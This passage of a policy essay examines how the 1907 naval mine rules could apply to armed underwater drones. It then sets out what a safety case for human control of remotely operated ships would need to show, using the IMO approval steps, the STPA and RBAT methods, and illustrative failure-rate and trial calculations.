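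The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some observers want governments to prepare for a separate process in which no single country can block the result. Such a process could produce a stronger treaty, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

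### What the mine and torpedo rules offer

Governments first agreed limits on naval weapons that nobody can recall in 1907. The main rules of Hague Convention VIII are:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- A moored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

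States that use moored mines must also take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. They must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop monitoring the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

The convention does not mention vehicles that select targets. Read literally, it would cover a torpedo that a UUV fires but not the UUV itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a navy that wants to close a strait, either with mines or with autonomous weapons that attack vessels entering a zone, and ask whether the 1907 rules on deactivation apply to the autonomous weapons. The purpose of those rules applies at least as strongly to a UUV, since it can carry the danger to new places.

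If applied to UUVs, the rule for drifting mines would require an armed UUV moving at three knots to disarm within three nautical miles of losing contact, which rules out the three-week mission. The rule for moored mines is less strict and would let a UUV stay armed inside a fixed area, as long as it disarmed on leaving. The torpedo rule suggests that a UUV whose attack has failed should not look for another target without a new order.

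The moored mine is the most useful model for a navy, but its method of disarming does not transfer well to a UUV. A broken cable can disarm a mine mechanically, whereas a submerged UUV must estimate its position without GPS, and a current can carry it out of its operating area undetected. The UUV should therefore disarm when its position estimate becomes too uncertain to confirm that it is inside the area, as well as when the estimate places it outside.

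The old rules also don't regulate how targets are chosen, because a contact mine sinks whatever touches it. They protect civilians by limiting where mines are a danger and for how long. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a vessel's presence in a closed zone is enough to make it a target. It should not be, since a fishing boat that missed the warning is still a civilian vessel. A UUV that selects targets could improve on the contact mine if it can distinguish civilian vessels from military ones.

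Time limits reduce the risk of misidentification even when recognition is good. Suppose 1,000 civilian vessels pass within range of a UUV over three weeks, and it mistakes one in 1,000 for a warship. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. Over 12 hours, with about 24 vessels passing, it is about 2%. But the errors may not be independent. If a common type of trawler sounds like a patrol boat, the UUV could misidentify every trawler of that type, and a shorter mission would help much less.

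Warnings are harder to reconcile with how navies would want to use these vehicles. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached the humanitarian principles underlying the 1907 convention by laying mines off Nicaragua without any warning. A court could apply the same principles to armed UUVs. Announcing a danger zone would reduce the secrecy that makes UUVs attractive, though navies that lay mines already face the same problem.

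The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), listed limits of this kind on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. It also provided for weapons to deactivate or destroy themselves in time.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require an operator to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A UUV without a communications link can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before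 use. Unlike the 1907 convention, the directive sets no fixed time limit, so three weeks could be acceptable if the commander intended it and the officials agreed.

### Who would allow an armed UUV without a link

The table shows how the main positions apply to the three-week mission and to a much narrower one, in which a UUV may attack only warships in a small declared area for a few hours.

| Position | Three weeks among civilian shipping | A few hours, warships only |
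|---|---|---|
| Article 36's 2013 paper | No | No, unless a person starts each attack |
| Stop Killer Robots | No | Only if the limits count as meaningful control |
| ICRC | No | Possibly, if no civilians are present |
| Expert group's July 2026 draft | Only if people can anticipate and limit its effects | Probably |
| US directive | Possibly, after senior review | Yes, after senior review |
| Russia | Each State decides under existing law | Each State decides under existing law |

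According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's answer for the narrow mission follows from its wish to confine these weapons to "situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present" (quoted by Persi Paoli and colleagues).

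The three views of control at sea divide differently here than they do over cargo ships. People who insist on human takeover would reject both missions. Supporters of control through design limits could accept the narrow one, if the vehicle responded to the reasons for sparing a ship and a commander who understood it accepted responsibility. Albrecht and colleagues would let some safe civilian vessels operate without meaningful human control, but they are strict here because they hold that people must make the decisions where responsibility gaps are intolerable, and a decision to kill is the clearest example. Neither vehicle would have been ready for certification by the standard Cummings set in 2019, because each has to identify moving targets.

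A stricter standard for weapons is justified, but the best version does not require a communications link. A link is valuable if the person at the other end can learn something that would change the decision. Where no link is available, the 1907 model suggests five conditions that should replace it: a target that is military by nature, a declared area, a period short enough for the commander's assessment to hold, one attack per order, and a weapon that disarms itself in case of doubt. The armed mission in the two-mission study fails the duration condition, and probably the area condition too.

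Foreign governments could not easily check any of this, because they can't see a submerged vehicle's settings. They would have to rely on the navy's own reviewers, who would need evidence that the UUV disarms when its time runs out, when it may have left its area and when its attack has failed.

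## What a safety case for human control would have to show

Before a company can sail a cargo ship with nobody on board, it has to convince a flag State that the ship will be safe. If it relies on an operator ashore, it needs evidence about that person as well as about the software, the communications link and the fallback states. The MASS Code's approval process would collect most of this evidence. But it doesn't require the company to explain how the evidence, taken together, shows that the ship will be safe, which is the purpose of a safety case.

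### The steps to a certificate

Chapter 6 of the IMO's Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap:

1. The company submits a "concept of operations", which describes the ship, its operational envelope, its fallback states and the role of people. It adds a first risk assessment and a draft "approval basis", which sets out what it will have to demonstrate.
2. For preliminary approval, the company submits a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks belong to people and which to software, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, equipment failures and fallback states.
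3. The company tests the ship and its operations centre. Simulation can come first but "should not replace full-scale testing".
4. For final approval, the company submits the finished design, the test reports and a summary of why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one. Surveyors then inspect the ship before it gets its certificate.
5. Once the ship is in operation, surveyors return every year and may inspect its operating records. If the company changes the concept of operations, it repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

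A ship can start work during the third step with a provisional certificate, which the flag State limits to a stated period and area. The ship needs extra safeguards, such as operating in a different mode from the final design. For an uncrewed ship, the obvious safeguard is a temporary crew. That makes the trial safer but less informative, because an operator ashore may behave differently when people on the bridge can correct a mistake.

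The Code gives no figure for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", so the company and the flag State have to agree on how to assess it.

The summary in the fourth step comes closest to being an argument. It should "articulate the approach taken to demonstrating compliance with the approval basis", but a company could probably satisfy this with a list that matches each requirement to a test report. Such a list might show that the override works, the operators are certified and the alarms sound, but it would not show that an operator who hears an alarm in a narrow channel at night can still use the override in time.

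### Two methods for finding what could go wrong

The Code lets companies choose suitable methods for assessing risk and refers to several in a footnote. Two of them deal directly with how people and software share control.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controllers get back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for too short or too long a time. Finally, they look for what could cause each of the dangerous cases they found.

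System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits software and people because it covers hazards that can arise without any equipment breaking. For example, an operator might not order a ship to stop because the screen shows a picture that is 30 seconds old. The order might also be dangerous because the ship is in a shipping lane, or come too late because the operator was dealing with another ship. The analysis could lead to a requirement that the screen show the age of the picture. But STPA doesn't show how often the problem will occur or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

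The other method is the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). EMSA wants it to help national authorities in the EU analyse and approve preliminary designs. The EU suggested it to the IMO in the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023).

*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's 19 steps. Analysts divide the voyage into functions, such as adjusting speed while docking, and record which person or software performs each. They work out how each function could fail and the worst credible result. Then they look for safeguards that would still prevent an accident.

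The effectiveness rating normally rises by one level for each safeguard. Built-in fault handling in a standard critical system is rated "Moderate". One effective safeguard on top of that raises the rating to "Medium", two raise it to "High", and the scale continues up to four safeguards. A safeguard counts only if it is independent of the original failure and of the other safeguards.

This rule limits how much credit a company can claim for a human operator. One operator may take part in several safeguards, but each safeguard needs a separate way of detecting the danger. In an example about a faulty voyage plan, Kvinnesland and colleagues list three safeguards: a collision and grounding system, an operator who watches the cameras and radar, and a grounding alarm from the electronic chart. They rate the combination "High", the level for two safeguards, because they count only those that work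 whatever caused the problem.

RBAT also distinguishes active supervision, where the operator watches continuously, from passive supervision, where the operator waits for an alert. Passive supervision may lower the rating by one level in many situations, because nobody is looking for dangers that the software has missed. Analysts should also check what happens when two ships need attention at once. A company that wants one operator to run three ships would therefore have to show how this affects its risk assessment.

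The method has an important weakness for judging human control, because analysts can only accept or reject a safeguard. An operator who succeeds 99% of the time and one who succeeds 80% of the time could each count as one safeguard. Analysts are supposed to look for hindrances, such as misleading information or too little time. If they are unsure, they are supposed to do a more detailed study, and the quality of that study would matter more than the final rating.

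### Frameworks for making the argument

RBAT calls for an explicit argument only in unusual cases. A company that claims a critical system performs better than the standard ratings assume should justify that claim in an "Assurance Case or similar". Kvinnesland and colleagues leave the company to decide how to do so.

Researchers at the University of York have published a method for making safety cases for autonomous systems in general, not only ships (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* provides templates for arguments and a process for collecting the evidence to support them. A template makes it harder to leave out a step, though a company could still fill it with weak evidence.

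York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *BOAUT demonstrator project final report* covers how a remote operations centre might contribute to the safety of autonomous vessels. *Toward a structured framework for control performance and safety assessment* (Garofano, Pang and Negenborn, 2025) proposes performance indicators for the ship's control system and a common way to collect test data in simulations and on real vessels. This framework could supply evidence about how well the software steers, but a safety case for human control also needs data on the people supervising it.

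The British Ministry of Defence's technical authority argues that a crewed naval vessel is safe to operate, while the Royal Navy argues that it will operate the vessel safely. A similar division between builder and operating company would suit a remotely operated ship, provided that someone checks what each assumes about the other. Otherwise, the builder might assume that operators will notice a faint warning on the screen, while the company assumes that the builder has made the warning impossible to miss.

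### The argument as a tree

The claims in a safety case are often arranged as a tree. For a ship under human control, the main claim could be that *a responsible person can keep the vessel safe throughout its operational envelope*. Six narrower claims would have to support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the operator whenever a danger needs a person | Trials with unexpected hazards, including some that the software misses | Software that hasn't detected a boat won't raise an alarm about it |
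| The operator understands the situation | Simulator tests that ask what is happening and what will happen next | The screen may be wrong for the same reason as the software |
| The operator has enough time | Response times, including the slowest, compared with the time available on each part of the route | Slow responses are rare in tests, and another ship may need help |
| The operator has the authority to act | Written powers, and records of operators stopping ships without penalty | An operator may hesitate when stopping costs the company money |
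| The override works | Tests at sea with the navigation system disabled | The override may depend on the equipment that failed |
| The vessel stays safe if any of these fails | Tests of each fallback state in the places where the ship would use it | The fallback state may depend on the same equipment or be dangerous in that place |

The first five claims must all be true at the same time, because an operator with full authority and a perfect override can do nothing about a danger that nobody has noticed. The sixth claim covers cases where one of the first five turns out to be false.

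How much the sixth claim can contribute depends on what someone means by human control. People who insist on human takeover could accept it as a backup to the other five claims, but not as a replacement for them. Supporters of control through design limits would count a fallback state as human control if it responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it is accountable for the result. Albrecht and colleagues might let some ships sail based on the sixth claim alone, without calling them meaningfully controlled.

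The words "throughout its operational envelope" mean that if the envelope includes fog, darkness and ten ships nearby, the company needs evidence for all three together. It can also narrow the envelope, for example by keeping the ship in port when visibility is poor. This may cost the company less than proving that an operator can cope, and it gives the flag State a clear condition to enforce.

### Where the tree is weakest

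The claim about alerts is the hardest to test, because the company has to look for dangers that its own software can't detect. Switching off a sensor and checking for an alarm won't reveal them. The testers should also put objects that the software is likely to misidentify, such as a half-sunken container, in the ship's path and check whether the operator notices them without an alarm, which an operator who is supervising passively is unlikely to do.

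Better displays could strengthen the claim about understanding. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a proposal for gradual certification, would require the interface to show the software's planned path alongside sensor data and equipment status. An operator could then see that the ship is about to turn towards a fishing boat. But if the boat is missing from both the radar picture and the camera image, the planned path will look safe.

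Evidence on whether an operator has enough time to act is scarcest for fleets. *Foundation models on the bridge* reported in December 2025 that its authors knew of no published demonstration in which one operator reliably supervised several vessels in realistic conditions. Until one is published, a safety case for one operator supervising three ships would have to rely on the company's own trials, and a flag State should ask to see the raw results.

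A safety case needs more than a job description to show that operators have the authority to stop the ship. Operators who know they can stop it may still hesitate if their manager complained the last time someone did. A regulator could ask how often operators intervened, how often the intervention proved unnecessary, and what happened to those operators afterwards. If a busy centre has no unnecessary interventions, its operators may be waiting too long to act.

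RBAT gives a useful example of a chain of backups for the override. If the navigation system fails, the operator can use a joystick connected to a separate controller on the ship. If that fails too, the operator can control each thruster through a second backup controller, and as a last resort shut the thrusters down over a dedicated communication channel. This would protect well against equipment failures. But Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that it adds little when all the equipment is working and the ship is heading for rocks, because nobody will use the backups until someone notices the danger.

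### What the failure rates might look like

Suppose the software mishandles one encounter with another vessel in 1,000. The link to shore is down one time in 100, and when it works, the operator fails to rescue the ship one time in ten. These figures are only illustrative. A rescue fails if the link is down or if the operator fails:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.1) = 0.109

The combined failure rate is therefore 0.001 × 0.109, or about 1.1 in 10,000 encounters. Without the operator, it would be 10 in 10,000.

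This calculation assumes that the operator does as well in encounters where the software fails as in any others. Suppose the software makes its mistakes in fog, which also hides the other vessel from the operator's cameras. If the operator fails in half of these encounters, the combined rate rises to about 5 in 10,000. The operator might still have succeeded nine times in ten in drills, if most took place in clear weather.

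| Assumptions | Failures per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.1 |
| Link down one time in 1,000 instead of 100 | 1.0 |
| Operator fails one time in 20 instead of ten | 0.6 |
| Fog affects both software and operator | 5 |
| No operator | 10 |

With these figures, even a much better link would hardly help, because the operator fails far more often than the link. A company would gain more from improving the operator's displays or reducing the number of ships per operator. It would gain most from a sensor that works in fog, such as a better radar, if the operator could use it independently of the navigation software.

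If the ship met 20 vessels a day for 300 days a year, the original figures would imply about 0.65 unresolved failures a year, and the fog figures about three. Not all of these would be collisions, because the other vessel would often move out of the way. To compare the ship with a conventional one, the company would need to know how often officers on a bridge mishandle similar encounters and how often the other vessel then avoids a collision.

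A more basic objection to such figures comes from the experts who worked on RBAT, who concluded that probabilities are unsuitable for "systematic" failures, such as programming errors and missing requirements (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024, *RBAT Part 3 Final Report*). The flaw may be in the system from the first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances occur. For example, software that can't recognise a dredger may fail every time it meets one, rather than at random.

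The objection is right about what causes the failures, but the figures can still be useful. "One in 1,000" can mean that the software can't handle one in every 1,000 encounters on this route. The figure would then apply only to that route and that version of the software. A ship with an excellent record between two quiet ports could do much worse near a harbour full of dredgers. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most, which here is that the operator is independent of the software.

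### How many trials would be enough

Suppose the flag State wants 95% confidence that the combined failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of completing *n* independent encounters without a failure would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 encounters. The company would therefore need about that many encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurred.

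At 6,000 encounters a year, one ship would take five years to complete 30,000. Ten identical ships could do it in six months, if they used the same software and sailed in similar waters. But a ship whose true rate was 1.1 in 10,000, as in the original example, would have about a 4% chance of passing. To have a good chance of passing, a ship must be much safer than the limit.

Even a perfect result could hide the problem with fog. If 2% of the encounters took place in fog, only 600 of the 30,000 trials would cover it. Zero failures in 600 trials would show only that the failure rate in fog is probably below about 1 in 200. The company would have to test fog separately or exclude it from the envelope.

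The record would also contain little evidence about the operator. If the software mishandles one encounter in 1,000, the operator would need to intervene in only about 30 of 30,000 trial encounters, and the rest would test the software alone.

A company could save time by testing the software and the operator separately. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would show that the software's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 29 rescues without a failure would show that the operator's is below 1 in 10. Multiplying the two would give a combined rate of about 1 in 10,000, before allowing for the link. The multiplication is valid only if the software's mistakes don't make the operator's job harder, and the fog example suggests they might. The 29 rescues should therefore use situations in which the software has failed, not a random selection.

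A test that requires 29 successes in a row is also strict, because an operator who fails only one time in 20 would have a 23% chance of passing. A larger test that allowed a few failures would be fairer to a competent operator and give the flag State more information about the slow responses.

A simulator can test software in thousands of encounters overnight, but trials with human operators have to run in real time. If each trial took ten minutes, 30,000 of them would take 5,000 hours. An operator who faced one emergency after another would also be far more alert than one who had been watching a quiet screen since midnight. For the human part of the safety case, a few hundred realistic trials would be better evidence than thousands of quick ones.

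### The tree for an underwater vehicle without a link

The first five claims can't hold for an AUV that has no link while submerged, because nobody can receive its alerts or override it. The safety case has to focus instead on the person who approves the mission. Its main claim might be that *this person has limited the danger to others to an acceptable level until the vehicle is back in contact*.

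| Claim for a ship with a link | Claim for an AUV without one | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the operator | The approver has recent information about the area and the vehicle | Ice, currents or fishing boats may move after launch |
| The operator understands the situation | The approver knows what the vehicle will do in each foreseeable situation | Nobody has tested some combinations of faults |
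| The operator has enough time | The mission ends before the approver's information is out of date | Conditions may change sooner than expected |
| The operator has authority | The approver can shorten or refuse the mission | A delay wastes expensive time on a research ship |
| The override works | The vehicle recognises when to abandon the mission, and does so | A faulty sensor may hide the problem |
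| The vessel stays safe if any of these fails | The fallback suits each part of the route, and someone can find the vehicle afterwards | Surfacing may be dangerous under ice or in a shipping lane |

Mission length takes the place of the operator's response time. Suppose something important changes unexpectedly once every 100 hours on average. The chance of such a change is about 6% during a six-hour mission and 39% during a 50-hour one. If the vehicle's fallback works nine times in ten, the chance of an unresolved problem is about 0.6% for the short mission and 4% for the long one. The approver can reduce the risk by requiring the vehicle to surface more often, if surfacing is safe there.

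Past faults are the best source of evidence for this kind of case. Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor asked experts how likely each past fault of the British AUV Autosub 3 would be to cause the vehicle's loss in different settings, including under an ice shelf. They used the answers to estimate its chance of surviving missions of different lengths, which the owner could then compare with the risk it was willing to take.

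This is much better than approving a mission because the last one went well. It also addresses the lack of a formal procedure for assessing risk, which the inquiry into the loss of Autosub-2 criticised. But experts may share blind spots, and the method estimates the danger to the vehicle, so a safety case for a busy coast would need a separate estimate of the danger to other people. For example, an AUV that snags a fishing net may survive while the fishing boat gets into trouble.

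### What regulators have accepted so far

Regulators have approved autonomous and remotely operated vessels mostly by limiting what could go wrong. The Reach Remote 1 had been working for only about six months when its operator announced a permit to sail without a support vessel. Even if it had met 20 other vessels every day, it would have had only about 3,600 encounters by then. If none had involved a failure, that would show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,200 encounters. The Norwegian authority can't have relied on operating statistics alone, which helps explain why it demanded extensive risk assessments.

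The Genbu's approval is evidence that a regulator can assess software that navigates a container ship. It is weak evidence that someone ashore could rescue such a ship, because the Genbu still has a crew.

In the British exemption for small remotely operated craft, by contrast, the regulator has in effect written part of the argument itself, so an owner who meets the conditions doesn't have to prove each claim from the beginning. A speed limit of six knots gives the operator more time, constant supervision makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger, and the required recovery plan deals with a lost link. This is efficient for small, similar craft, but the owner of a cargo ship can't rely on small size and low speed to show that it is safe.

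These three approvals came from national authorities using their own procedures, and the two larger vessels got theirs before the MASS Code took effect. The companies' public announcements describe tests and permits without explaining how the evidence demonstrated an acceptable level of human control. Publishing even a shortened argument would help the next applicant and let other States judge whether to trust the certificate. Companies worried about revealing commercial secrets could leave out the software's design and still publish the limits, the assumed response times and the results of the takeover trials.

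### Whether safety cases deserve trust

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

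Leveson has argued that this is a risk of the method itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants analysts to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe, which is how STPA works. For a remote operations centre, they would begin with the ways an operator could fail to save the ship and only then ask whether the company had dealt with them.

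Supporters of safety cases can accept most of this. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them but make them shorter, easier to understand and more focused on risk. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for assurance, want authors to record the reasons a claim might be false and answer each one. The "strongest doubt" columns in the two trees could serve this purpose, especially if people outside the project fill them in.

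Offshore oil platforms provide the main maritime precedent. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators produce safety cases, and Britain made them compulsory. The reasoning also fits autonomous ships, because detailed rules tend to be out of date when designs are new and varied, and the company knows its own system best. It is hard to measure how much safety cases improved safety offshore, because the industry and its regulator changed in many other ways at the same time.

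A safety case also needs a reviewer who can find its mistakes. A small flag State may have nobody who can assess both image-recognition software and the alertness of remote operators. It can delegate the work to a classification society, but shipowners pay these societies and can choose between them. A second review by another State's experts would help with the first few large uncrewed ships, because a mistake could set a precedent.

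The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024) reports that most people at a maritime workshop had gone from having no confidence in how safety assurance for autonomy was developing to being "somewhat confident". The change may reflect real progress in the methods, but a regulator should give the survey little weight, because the people behind the Nimrod's safety case were confident too.

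A safety case would be more convincing if the company stated in advance which results would prove it wrong. For example, the company might assume that 95% of its operators respond to an alert within four minutes. It would record every response, and if more than 5% took longer, it would have to reduce the number of ships per operator or keep the ships farther from traffic. The flag State could check the figures at each annual survey. The Code's 30-day minimum for storing data would be too short, so the certificate should require the company to keep response times for at least a year.
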